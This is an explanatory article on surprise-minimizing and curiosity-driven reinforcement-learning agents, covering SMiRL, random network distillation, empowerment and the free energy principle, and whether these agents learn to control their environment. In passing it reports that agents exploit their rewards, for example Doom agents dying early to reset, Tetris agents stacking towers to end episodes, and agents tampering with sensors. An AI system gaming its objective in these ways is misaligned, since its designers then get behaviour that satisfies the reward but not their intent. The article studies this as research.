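# Surprise-Minimizing and Curiosity-Driven Agents in Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Either Learns to Control Its Environment

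## Rewards that an agent gives itself, and what counts as control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game, a maze, or a simulated robot body and the floor under it. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Many environments run in episodes, which end when the game is lost or time runs out, and then the agent starts again. The agent sometimes sees the whole state, but often it gets only an observation, which is a partial or noisy view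 such as a camera image of one side of a room.

Usually a person writes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field (Murphy, 2024), describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may not match what the person wanted. For example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Second, the reward may be so rare that the agent never finds it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play.

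An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience, without a task score. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) also requires that the computation use only information available to the agent. Researchers either combine an intrinsic reward with a sparse task reward or train the agent on it alone.

A surprise-minimizing agent receives intrinsic reward for familiar, predictable states, while a curious agent receives it for novelty, prediction error, or learning something. Curiosity can help because an agent that seeks new things may discover useful skills. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) argues for minimizing surprise instead, because realistic environments already produce many unexpected events, so keeping things steady may be the harder and more instructive problem. Whether either kind of agent learns to control its environment depends on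 what its reward measures, which takes a little information theory to explain.

### Surprise, entropy and information gain

The surprise of an observation $x$ is

$$-\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to $x$ beforehand. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, one particular pattern of eight coin flips (probability 1/256) carries 8, and a certain event carries none. Other definitions exist. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) sets this one, Shannon surprise, beside Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes a model's beliefs. The two can come far apart, because Shannon surprise registers rarity and not knowledge gained, as *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) stresses. Next week's lottery numbers will be very surprising, and will teach nobody anything about the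 week after.

Entropy is average surprise:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

State entropy is the entropy of the distribution of states an agent visits. It is low for an agent that sits in one corner of a still room and high for one that roams everywhere. It is also high for an agent that sits still while the room changes, if the state includes the room.

A surprise minimizer needs a density model, $p_\theta(s)$, which estimates how often each state occurs. Berseth and colleagues set the reward to $\log p_\theta(s)$, which is minus the surprise and can't exceed zero when the states are discrete. They fit the density model to the current episode alone, so states have to become familiar again in each new episode.

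Curious agents often use the same quantity with the opposite sign and a different model. Their model predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and the action $a$, and the reward is $-\log q(s'\mid s,a)$. If the model assumes Gaussian errors with fixed variance, this reward is the squared prediction error, up to scaling and a constant, so "surprise" and "prediction error" mean nearly the same thing for these agents. Some curious agents instead receive a novelty bonus, such as $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ counts visits to the state. Others are rewarded for learning progress, which is how much a model update reduces prediction error.

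Why would a prediction fail? Burda and colleagues list four reasons: too little data, randomness in the environment, a model too limited for the job or missing some input, and training that does not find the best model available. Too little data is model uncertainty, which more experience removes. Randomness is irreducible noise, which no amount of experience removes. For an ideal learner that holds a probability distribution over its model's parameters $\theta$, given data $D$, the expected surprise of the next observation $o$ splits exactly:

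$$H(o\mid D) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[H(o\mid\theta)] + I(o;\theta\mid D).$$

The first term on the right is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true parameters. The second is the expected information gain about the model. It equals the average of $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid o,D)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)$, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs and is zero if they stay the same.

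The same identity holds with the current hidden state $z$ in place of $\theta$, but the two gains behave very differently. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. An agent that knows everything about the die gains no information about the model from a throw, but it still gains $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, about the state, because it learns which face is up.

### A room with a screen, a card and a switch

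A hypothetical agent is in a room with a screen, a card and a switch, and it sees only what it turns to. The screen shows eight bits, each set by a new coin flip at every step. The card shows eight bits that are the same in every episode. The switch freezes the screen on the next pattern until the episode ends.

Suppose the agent's predictive model already contains the rules of the screen and the switch and lacks only the bits on the card, for which all 256 patterns are equally likely. Suppose also a simple density model of the kind Murphy calls beta-Bernoulli. For each of the eight positions, it counts the zeros and ones observed this episode, with both counts starting at one. After $n$ identical observations, it gives the same bit a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

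The table gives the reward in bits for the first step and for the step after a hundred steps of the same behaviour. In the switch case, the agent presses the switch once and then keeps facing the stopped screen.

| Behaviour | Prediction error: first, later | Information gain about the model: first, later | Negative surprise: first, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the screen | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | −8, about −8 |
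| Read the card | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | −8, −0.11 |
| Press the switch | 8, 0 | 0, 0 | −8, −0.11 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error collects 800 bits from a hundred steps of the running screen, but only 8 bits in total from the card. It always has a reason to leave the switch alone, because pressing it would end the steady reward from the screen. This tendency to stay with a source of irreducible noise is called the noisy-TV problem.

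Information gain about the model rewards the agent for the card only once. Any further reward depends on what the agent knows at the start. If its model gave even odds that the switch worked, finding out would add about one bit, and after that the agent would have no reason either to press the switch or to refrain. If it also had to learn that the screen's bits were fair, and began by treating every bias as equally likely, the first look at the screen would give about 2.2 bits and the 101st about 0.06. Information gain about the current hidden state gives 8 bits for every new pattern on the running screen, and this reward never runs out, as with the die.

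The surprise minimizer loses about 820 bits over a hundred steps of watching the running screen, and about 53 over a hundred steps if it either stops the screen with the switch or turns to the card. Its reward therefore favors getting away from the running screen, but doesn't favor the switch over the card. If the agent always sees the screen and the card together, so that its state holds all sixteen bits, turning to the card no longer helps. After a hundred steps, it still loses about 8.1 bits a step if the screen is running, compared with about 0.2 if the screen has been stopped throughout.

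### Hiding, predicting and stopping

An agent can make its experience predictable in three ways. It can hide from the disturbance by turning to the card while the screen keeps changing. It can learn to predict the screen. This is impossible when the bits are random, but if they followed a fixed sequence, the agent could learn it and no longer be surprised, even though the screen changed at every step. Or it can stop the disturbance by pressing the switch. Only stopping the disturbance is environmental control, because only that changes what the environment does. The extreme case of hiding is the dark-room problem, in which a surprise minimizer settles where nothing happens and does nothing else.

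Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *Information is Power* with a goat in a field. They expect an agent rewarded for predictable observations to move to wherever plants, animals and weather vary least. An agent rewarded for certainty about the current state should find the goat and keep track of it, but it has no reason to stop the goat from wandering if the wandering is predictable. If the agent's reward also falls when its estimate of the state keeps changing, it has a reason to build a fence to confine the goat.

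Some cases are borderline. Berseth and colleagues draw a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. The shelter changes the ground it stands on but not the weather. It seems best to say that the robot controls that ground and avoids the weather, so a claim of control has to name the part of the environment being controlled.

### How studies measure control

The most direct way to measure control is by counting. In one environment that Rhinehart and colleagues built, particles drift about a room until the agent tags them, and the researchers report the fraction of particles stopped. In another, based on the shooting game Doom, they report the number of monsters killed. They also report how many of these objects were in the agent's view. Many in view but few stopped suggests that the agent is watching, while few of either suggests that it is hiding. This method requires the experimenter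 to decide beforehand which objects matter and to read their true positions from the simulator. A count can also combine different outcomes. In a third environment, with a bouncing box, "captured" covered both an agent that tended to freeze the box and one that tended to pin it near a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent.

Another method compares the entropy of the agent's states with that of a random policy's states. A large drop can indicate control, particularly in an unstable environment, where states grow more varied unless the agent acts against it. In figures from Berseth and colleagues, the surprise minimizer lowered entropy relative to the random policy by 11.9 in the falling-blocks game Tetris and by 26.5 in the Atari game Gravitar. A curious agent, trained with the method of Burda and colleagues, raised it by only 1.5 in Tetris but by 30.8 in Gravitar. The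 larger drop in Gravitar doesn't necessarily show more control, because Tetris becomes disordered by itself, while Gravitar's states become varied mostly when the agent explores, so an agent there could lower its entropy a good deal just by not exploring. Berseth and colleagues therefore add the two differences and treat a negative total as a sign of instability. The total is −10.4 for Tetris and 4.3 for Gravitar.

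The choice of states used to compute the entropy also matters. If they are the agent's observations, the agent can lower the entropy by looking away from moving objects as well as by stopping them. Rhinehart and colleagues use the objects' true positions, which keep changing while the agent looks away.

Task scores are the easiest measure to collect. The agent trains without the score, and researchers check it afterwards, using measures such as rows cleared in Tetris, damage taken from fireballs, or the share of episodes in which a simulated humanoid falls. A good score shows that the behaviour is useful by some standard, but not necessarily that the agent controls its environment. An agent that dodges fireballs takes less damage, for example, but doesn't stop enemies from throwing them. The score can also rise as a by-product of exploration. When Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's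 Revenge on curiosity alone, the game score rose because some actions that earn points, such as taking a key, also open the way to new rooms. The agents had no incentive to repeat those actions once they had become routine, and the scores were not consistently high.

Empowerment is the measure with the most theory behind it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

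$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $I(A;S'\mid s)$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the later reading $S'$, or how many bits someone could learn about the action from the reading alone. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In the open part of a grid maze, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment of $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor, where it can only stay or go back, it has 1 bit.

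Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. It also depends on the number of steps considered. Belikov describes an environment that shows the agent nothing until it has taken two actions and then shows whether they differed, so empowerment is zero over one step and 1 bit over two. Researchers mostly use approximations because computing empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes.

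Rhinehart and colleagues object that empowerment concerns control over future observations, whereas the entropy of the environment's states concerns the environment itself. The room example supports their objection. An agent that sees only what it turns to, and has already read the card, has a one-step empowerment of about 0.98 bits while the screen runs and 1 bit once the screen has stopped. Nearly all of that comes from the choice between looking at the screen and looking at the card, and the switch has little effect on the value.

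## Theory: why minimizing surprise can lead to control, or to hiding

In the room with the screen, a surprise minimizer gets as much reward for turning to the card as for pressing the switch. Whether it learns to do one or the other depends on its surroundings and on exactly how it computes its reward. Among surprise-minimizing methods, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), from Berseth and colleagues, has the clearest derivation.

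### From state entropy to a reward

SMiRL starts from a goal about entropy. Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that an agent following a given policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. The goal is a policy that keeps the sum of the entropies $H(d_t)$ over an episode as low as possible. The agent can't calculate this sum, because it doesn't know $d_t$. It has only the states it has visited so far and a density model $p_\theta$ that it fits to them. The average surprise under that model is

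$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t}[-\log p_\theta(s)] = H(d_t) + \mathrm{KL}(d_t\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The KL term measures how wrong the density model is. It is never negative, so average surprise is an upper bound on entropy. Adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_t H(d_t)\;\le\;-\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_t}\big[\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)\big],$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the parameters fitted to the states before step $t$. The two sides are equal if the model is accurate. To lower the right-hand side, the agent maximizes the reward

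$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

Strictly, the bound holds for a density model chosen independently of the state it scores, but SMiRL fits its model to the same episode. Suppose the agent freezes the screen on a different random pattern in every episode. Across episodes, the entropy of the screen at any given step is still 8 bits, but within each episode surprise falls almost to zero because the pattern stays the same. SMiRL therefore rewards constancy within an episode, which the agent can achieve without being able to choose the pattern.

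The same state can earn different rewards at different times. A Tetris board with an empty left column is familiar if that column has been empty all episode, and surprising if it has usually been full. A policy that received only the state could not distinguish these cases, so Berseth and colleagues also give it the model's parameters $\theta_t$. They add the time step $t$ because each observation changes the model less as the episode goes on. The fifth state makes up a fifth of the average, but the 401st makes up only 1/401. With all three inputs, their next values and the reward depend only on their current values and the action, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, the kind that standard reinforcement learning algorithms solve.

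Each episode begins with an empty history. At every step the policy picks an action from $(s_t,\theta_t,t)$ and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. The agent computes its reward, $\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, and only then adds the new state to the history and refits the model. If it refit the model first, every new state would already be partly familiar when the reward was computed. An action therefore changes both where the agent is and which states the model will assign high probability later. After each batch of episodes, a standard algorithm uses the stored steps to improve the policy.

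The density models are simple. In Tetris, the model holds a separate probability for each cell of the board being full. For the simulated humanoid robots, it holds a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each joint angle and velocity, and the reward, up to a constant, is

$$-\sum_i\left(\log\sigma_i+\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The first part favors features that vary little, and the second favors values close to the episode's average. In some experiments, Berseth and colleagues also compress the states with a neural network trained across episodes. The reward then changes as the network learns, and the problem is no longer strictly Markovian, but they found that this did not hurt the results.

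### One on/off feature

A single feature that is either on or off is enough to show what this reward favors. Suppose the model adds one to each count, as in the room example. Berseth and colleagues use the plain frequency in Tetris, which, taken literally, gives an infinite penalty the first time a feature changes. The extra count avoids that. If the feature is on in $k$ of $n$ steps, the total surprise is

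$$\ln\left[(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of orders in which the $k$ steps could have fallen. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Over 10 steps, the total surprise from a constant feature is ln 11, or 2.40 nats, and from a random feature that is on for half the steps it is ln 2772, or 7.93 nats. If the agent stops the random feature after four steps, two on and two off, the total is ln 495, or 6.20 nats. The table also includes other episode lengths and a feature that is never stopped but is off only one step in five.

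| Behaviour of the feature | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.79 | 2.40 | 3.04 |
| Random, split as evenly as possible | 4.09 | 7.93 | 15.17 |
| Random for four steps, then stopped | 4.09 | 6.20 | 8.29 |
| Off one step in five | 3.40 | 6.20 | 11.53 |

Stopping the random feature lowers total surprise by 1.72 nats over 10 steps and by 6.88 over 20. Now suppose the agent can either live with mild noise or go through four steps of full noise to reach a stop. Mild noise gives less total surprise over five steps, and the two options are equal over 10. Over 20, stopping gives over 3 nats less, because each further constant step adds less surprise than the last, while mild noise keeps adding about half a nat per step. A longer horizon therefore favors accepting disorder early to get order later. Many algorithms discount later rewards, which shortens the horizon.

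The total surprise depends on the counts, not the order. A light that alternates between on and off produces 7.93 nats of surprise over 10 steps, the same as 10 coin flips that split evenly, even though the alternation is easy to predict. Learning to predict the disturbance, one of the three ways to make experience predictable, therefore doesn't help an agent with this density model, so the agent has to stop the light or get away from it.

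### Why surprise minimization is not curiosity in reverse

SMiRL measures surprise within one episode, while curious agents usually measure it against all their earlier experience, as Berseth and colleagues point out. So the two rewards can favor the same thing, even though SMiRL's looks like a novelty bonus with the sign changed. Suppose an agent in its ten-thousandth episode opens a door for the first time and spends the rest of the episode in the still room behind it. The novelty bonus is high because the room is new compared with the earlier episodes, and surprise within the episode soon falls because the room stays the same.

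Both rewards can also be low at once. After a million steps of watching the random screen, the agent has seen each of the 256 patterns about 3,900 times, and a novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ has shrunk to about 0.016. Each new pattern still carries nearly 8 bits of surprise within the episode, so the reward for avoiding surprise is low too. A novelty bonus can therefore help a surprise minimizer find calm places it would not otherwise have tried, and Berseth and colleagues combine the two for this purpose.

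### The free energy principle and the dark room

Berseth and colleagues took their inspiration from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. It starts from the fact that a living thing can survive only in a narrow range of states. To stay alive, it has to keep having experiences that are probable for its kind, meaning those with low surprise. *The graphical brain* (2017) gives the examples of not looking directly at the sun and keeping the activity of temperature receptors within the normal range.

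Computing surprise exactly would mean summing over every possible hidden cause of an observation, which is far too many, as Kenny (2025) explains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*. There is, however, a manageable upper bound, the variational free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid o)\big).$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $q(z)$ is the creature's belief about the hidden state $z$. Perception lowers $F$ by improving the belief, and action lowers it by changing what the creature observes. Active inference is the theory that treats choosing actions as this kind of inference.

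The obvious objection to surprise minimization is that animals don't look for a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. Surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns. If these are just the frequencies of the data it receives, its best plan is to go to the nearest dark room and never move. If the agent may use any interpretation, the problem goes away, but the principle that agents minimize surprise seems true by definition.

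Friston answers that the entropy of the sensory signals, $H(s)$, differs from their average surprise under the agent's own model, $H(s\mid m)$. In a dark room the entropy is low, but the average surprise is low only for a creature whose model predicts darkness, such as a cave-dwelling animal. Humans expect light, food and company, so they find the dark room surprising and leave.

Thornton responds with four imaginary camera robots at a football match, all of which minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another does nothing, because in its model blobs are normal. A third wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag, and the fourth recognizes an elephant on the pitch and flees. The principle of minimizing surprise therefore predicts very little until someone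 specifies the model. Friston accepts that surprise is relative to a model but holds that evolution selects the models, because those with low average surprise persist.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that the reply explains too little. Hunger wouldn't drive a pure error minimizer out of the room, since getting hungry in a room without food is perfectly predictable. The prediction "I don't stay in dark rooms" would drive it out, but they think this explanation is either false, because people make no such prediction, or trivial, because one could explain any behaviour by saying the creature predicted it. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

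Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend such predictions as a real mechanism in *Controlled Optimism*. An animal predicts adequate blood sugar and keeps predicting it even in a famine, so it has to remove the error by finding food. Other predictions gain or lose confidence through learning, and they say the theory becomes testable once someone specifies the organism and its initial expectations. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that calling a prediction optimistic already assumes a desire. They also raise the problem of pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to prevent it, but an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more.

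This dispute is about whether one principle can explain all human motivation. The triviality objection matters less for an artificial agent, because a designer can specify the agent's expectations and test what behavior they produce. But if the designer sets expectations that the agent can't revise, they serve the same function as a task reward.

### An agent with no built-in expectations

Friston's reply doesn't help an agent that has no such expectations. Suppose an agent has a fixed model that gives darkness a probability of 1/100. Each step in the dark has a surprise of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, however long the agent stays. An agent that learns its probabilities from the current episode, using the add-one rule, accumulates a total of only ln 101, or 4.62 nats, over a hundred dark steps. The dark room is one of the best places for this second kind of agent, which includes both SMiRL and the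 agent in Thornton's objection.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) also uses prior preferences to answer the dark-room problem. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) state that this answer is limited because it relies on built-in priors, which a reward without preferences doesn't have.

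A middle course is to give the agent initial expectations that it can revise. Berseth and colleagues do this by starting the episode's history with states chosen by a person, such as a desired Tetris board. If the history begins with 99 observations of light, the first dark step produces the full 4.62 nats of surprise. After a hundred dark steps, the probability of darkness has risen to 101/201, and the next dark step produces only 0.69 nats. The initial expectation weakens in this way unless the agent leaves the dark early or the designer makes the expectation permanent.

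### Expected free energy

Built-in expectations may explain why an animal leaves the dark room, but they don't explain why it explores. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) treats these as separate questions. Active inference answers the second with the expected free energy, a score for a planned course of action $\pi$, in which lower is better. Furutanpey and Dustdar write it with three terms. In simplified notation,

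$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o\mid C)] - I(z;o\mid\pi) - I(\theta;o,z\mid\pi).$$

The first term is the expected surprise of future observations under $p(o\mid C)$, the distribution of observations the agent prefers, and it serves as a task reward. The second is the expected information gain about the current hidden state, and the third is the expected information gain about the model's parameters. Both gains are subtracted, so an agent that minimizes $G$ seeks both kinds of information.

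Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, divide the score differently, into risk, ambiguity and novelty. Risk is the distance between the states the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable observations would remain even if the agent knew the state and the parameters. Novelty is the information gain about the parameters. One of their tests is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that shows which. If both arms are equally likely to hold the reward at the start, visiting the cue gives the agent ln 2 (0.69) nats of information about the hidden state, which lowers $G$ before the agent reaches any reward.

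In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz use this idea to answer Sun and Firestone. They argue that an agent has to know its world to keep surprise low over a long time, so it will leave the dark room to learn, accepting more surprise now to have less later. They add that the information terms arise naturally from the mathematics. Sun and Firestone object that "long" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and that people also reread favourite poems, which teaches them little.

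Three of the same four researchers dispute the usual derivation. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, take the ordinary free energy and move it to a future time step, averaging over observations that the agent has not yet made. They call the result the free energy of the future. The two scores differ in one place:

$$\text{free energy of the future} = \mathbb{E}[\ln q(z\mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,z)],$$
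$$\text{expected free energy} = \mathbb{E}[\ln q(z\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,z)].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the model with the agent's preferences built in. The upper line uses the belief after the observation, and the lower line uses the belief before it. The average difference between $\ln q(z\mid o)$ and $\ln q(z\mid\pi)$ is the information gain. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus this gain, so in their view the drive to explore is part of the definition. When they split the free energy of the future into accuracy and complexity, information gain appears with a plus sign, so minimizing the sum penalizes it. The free energy of the future is also an upper bound on expected surprise. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, and lowering it doesn't guarantee that surprise falls.

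Part of the argument in *Curious Inferences* survives this criticism. If beliefs are exact, the free energy of the future equals expected surprise and gives no bonus for information at any single step. Over many steps, however, information can still reduce total surprise. An agent that looks for the switch now can have a quiet room later, for the same reason that four noisy steps were worth accepting in the on/off example. A long horizon therefore justifies learning whatever will help to reduce surprise, but not a permanent bonus for learning, which the designer has to add separately.

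Later work adds the bonus more systematically. Millidge and colleagues propose minimizing the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it prefers, which produces the same information term. Nuijten and colleagues recover expected free energy from ordinary free energy minimization by adding "epistemic priors" to the model, which make informative plans more probable. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this approach to more of the model's parameters. It gives planning and perception a single objective, but the preference for information is built into the priors, so it still doesn't follow from minimizing surprise alone. Kenny drops expected free energy and uses one divergence for both perception and action.

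The dispute matters for control because an agent with flat preferences, meaning that it favors no observation over another, is curious and not a surprise minimizer. The first term of $G$ is then constant, so only the information terms affect what the agent does. It leaves the dark room, but if it counts information about the current hidden state, it may settle in front of the random screen and leave the switch alone. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes expected free energy in much this way, as information gain with costs or constraints added.

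Furutanpey and Dustdar drop the term for the hidden state, keep information gain about the parameters, and subtract a penalty for irreducible noise in the next state. Their agent should explore while it has something to learn and prefer states with little noise afterward. They say the penalty is their own addition. An agent can reduce it either by moving somewhere less noisy or by making its surroundings less noisy, so the objective still allows both hiding and control.

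Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, puts several rival theories into one form, in which an agent maximizes the variety of something subject to a constraint. In active inference, the constraint comes from the agent's model of what it should observe. In empowerment, the constraint is that the agent's actions determine which observation follows. A third theory, maximum occupancy, rewards variety in actions and states over the long run, so an agent that follows it avoids death, which would end its options. Of these three theories, only empowerment explicitly includes control in its formula. Kiefer notes an apparent conflict between maximizing the variety of observations and minimizing their surprise, and adds that active inference usually holds the model of preferred observations fixed while the agent acts. SMiRL has no fixed model of that kind.

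### When control should follow

Minimizing surprise leads to control only in some environments. The first requirement is a persistent disturbance. In a quiet environment, an agent that does nothing already has low surprise, and Berseth and colleagues expect their method to find only trivial policies there. A brief disturbance isn't enough either, because the agent can wait for it to end.

For surprise minimization to lead to control, the agent must also have no easier way to avoid surprise. Hiding in a closed room and stopping a machine can both bring surprise close to zero, so over a long episode the agent should choose whichever is easier. It can also stay in a quiet corner, look in a direction where nothing moves, tamper with its own sensors, or end the episode. With on/off features the reward is never positive, so ending the episode after one step limits the total loss to 0.69 nats per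 feature. Berseth and colleagues found that their Doom agents learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state, so the researchers made them invulnerable. In Tetris, they let the episode continue after a lost game, so that agents could no longer end it by quickly stacking the pieces into one tower.

Finally, some action must be able to stop the disturbance, and it must prevent more surprise over the remaining steps than it adds. Tetris with continuing episodes meets all these conditions, because pieces keep arriving, the state includes the whole board, and completing a row removes blocks. The theory predicts that the agent will control the board, though not the supply of pieces. In the Doom level where the agent can only dodge fireballs, it predicts avoidance. In Berseth and colleagues' HauntedHouse maze, enemies chase the agent but can't enter a safe room,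 so the best policy is to find that room and hide. These predictions are about the best policy for each reward. Training may not find that policy, especially if the agent has to pass through unfamiliar states to learn it, because SMiRL's reward contains no bonus for trying them.

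## Theory: what curiosity rewards, and why noise attracts it

Unlike a surprise minimizer, a curious agent gets a bonus for trying unfamiliar states, and its designer has to choose how to measure which states are worth trying. Most of the common measures reward reading a card that the agent hasn't read yet, but only some reward watching a screen of random bits.

### Errors and improvements

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its world model, a neural network that predicts the next input from all the earlier inputs and actions. The agent would look for situations that the network predicted badly, the network would learn from them, and as the errors fell the agent would get "bored" and move on. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, calls the assumption behind this optimistic, because a large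 error may come from randomness or from the network's own limits, and so doesn't always mean that the network is about to improve.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) had already proposed a remedy. An efficient explorer should avoid both what its model already predicts well and what its model is unlikely to learn, but a reward for errors discourages only the first. The new system therefore had a second module that learned how reliable the world model's predictions were in each situation, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate. When the agent faces noise, the estimate settles at a low reliability and stops changing, so the reward ends. Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent, sometimes at random and sometimes by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than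 with random exploration.

Schmidhuber (2010) lists a third version, from 1995, which rewards the agent in proportion to the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between its beliefs before and after learning. Most rewards in use today are versions of these three ideas.

### Rewards for prediction error

The simplest version trains a network $f$ to predict the next state and uses its squared error, $\|f(s,a)-s'\|^2$, as the reward. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from what a designer would like to reward, which is the distance between the true dynamics $P$ and the learned model $q$. This distance is part of the average surprise:

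$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[-\log q(s'\mid s,a)] = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q) + H(P).$$

The agent can compute its surprise after each step, but it doesn't know $P$, so it can't subtract the noise $H(P)$. Achiam and Sastry leave the noise in. This is reasonable while the model is still poor and the noise is small. But once the model is perfect, the KL term is zero and only the noise is left, so the agent prefers the noisiest transitions it can find. They argue that this may not matter if the agent has found the task reward by then, but that argument doesn't apply to an agent with no task.

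Another approach is to keep the noise out of what the network has to predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The leaves don't affect the agent, but it can never predict where each one will be, so rewarding it for errors in predicting pixels would keep it watching. They divide the sources of change in the agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as the leaves). They argue that good features should represent the first two and leave out the third.

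To learn such features, they train an inverse model, a network that receives two successive states and guesses which action came between them. It first turns each state into a list of features, $\phi(s)$. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s')-\phi(s')\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. The leaves don't help in guessing the action, so the features have no need to include them.

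The training goal fits things the agent controls better than things that merely affect it. An approaching vehicle doesn't reveal the agent's last action, so the features may leave it out. The method also fails when the agent itself causes the noise, as Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) acknowledge in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* with the example of a television with a remote control. Suppose a random new picture appears whenever the agent presses a button. To tell whether the agent pressed it, the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed, so its features have to represent something about the picture. The forward model can't predict those features because the next picture is random, so the agent's partial control over the television makes its noise rewarding.

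Burda and colleagues change what the agent predicts. In their method, random network distillation (RND), a predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the output of a target network $f$, whose random weights stay fixed, on the observations the agent meets. The reward is the squared prediction error, $\|\hat f(s')-f(s')\|^2$. The same observation always gives the same target output, so the problem has no irreducible noise, and the designer can choose a predictor capable of matching the target. The remaining error comes mainly from too little data, which makes the reward a kind of novelty bonus.

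Noise can still produce novelty. A screen of eight bits has only 256 patterns, and the predictor can learn them all. But a picture of 42 by 42 pixels, the size that Pathak and colleagues used, has $2^{1764}$ patterns even if each pixel is only black or white, so a random one will almost never appear twice. The reward then fades only if training on some noise pictures also lowers the error on others. Too much generalization would also be a problem, since a predictor that matched the target on every possible input would give no reward anywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training doesn't generalize that far.

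### Surprise that learning can remove

Information gain about the model takes the noise out by definition. For an agent with data $D$ and beliefs about the parameters $\theta$, the split of expected surprise from the first section becomes

$$H(s'\mid s,a,D) = I(\theta;s'\mid s,a,D) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the information gain, and the second is the expected irreducible noise. The identity holds because mutual information is symmetric. The amount the agent expects to learn about the parameters from observing the next state equals the amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce its expected surprise at that state. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe information gain as the surprise that the model can explain away.

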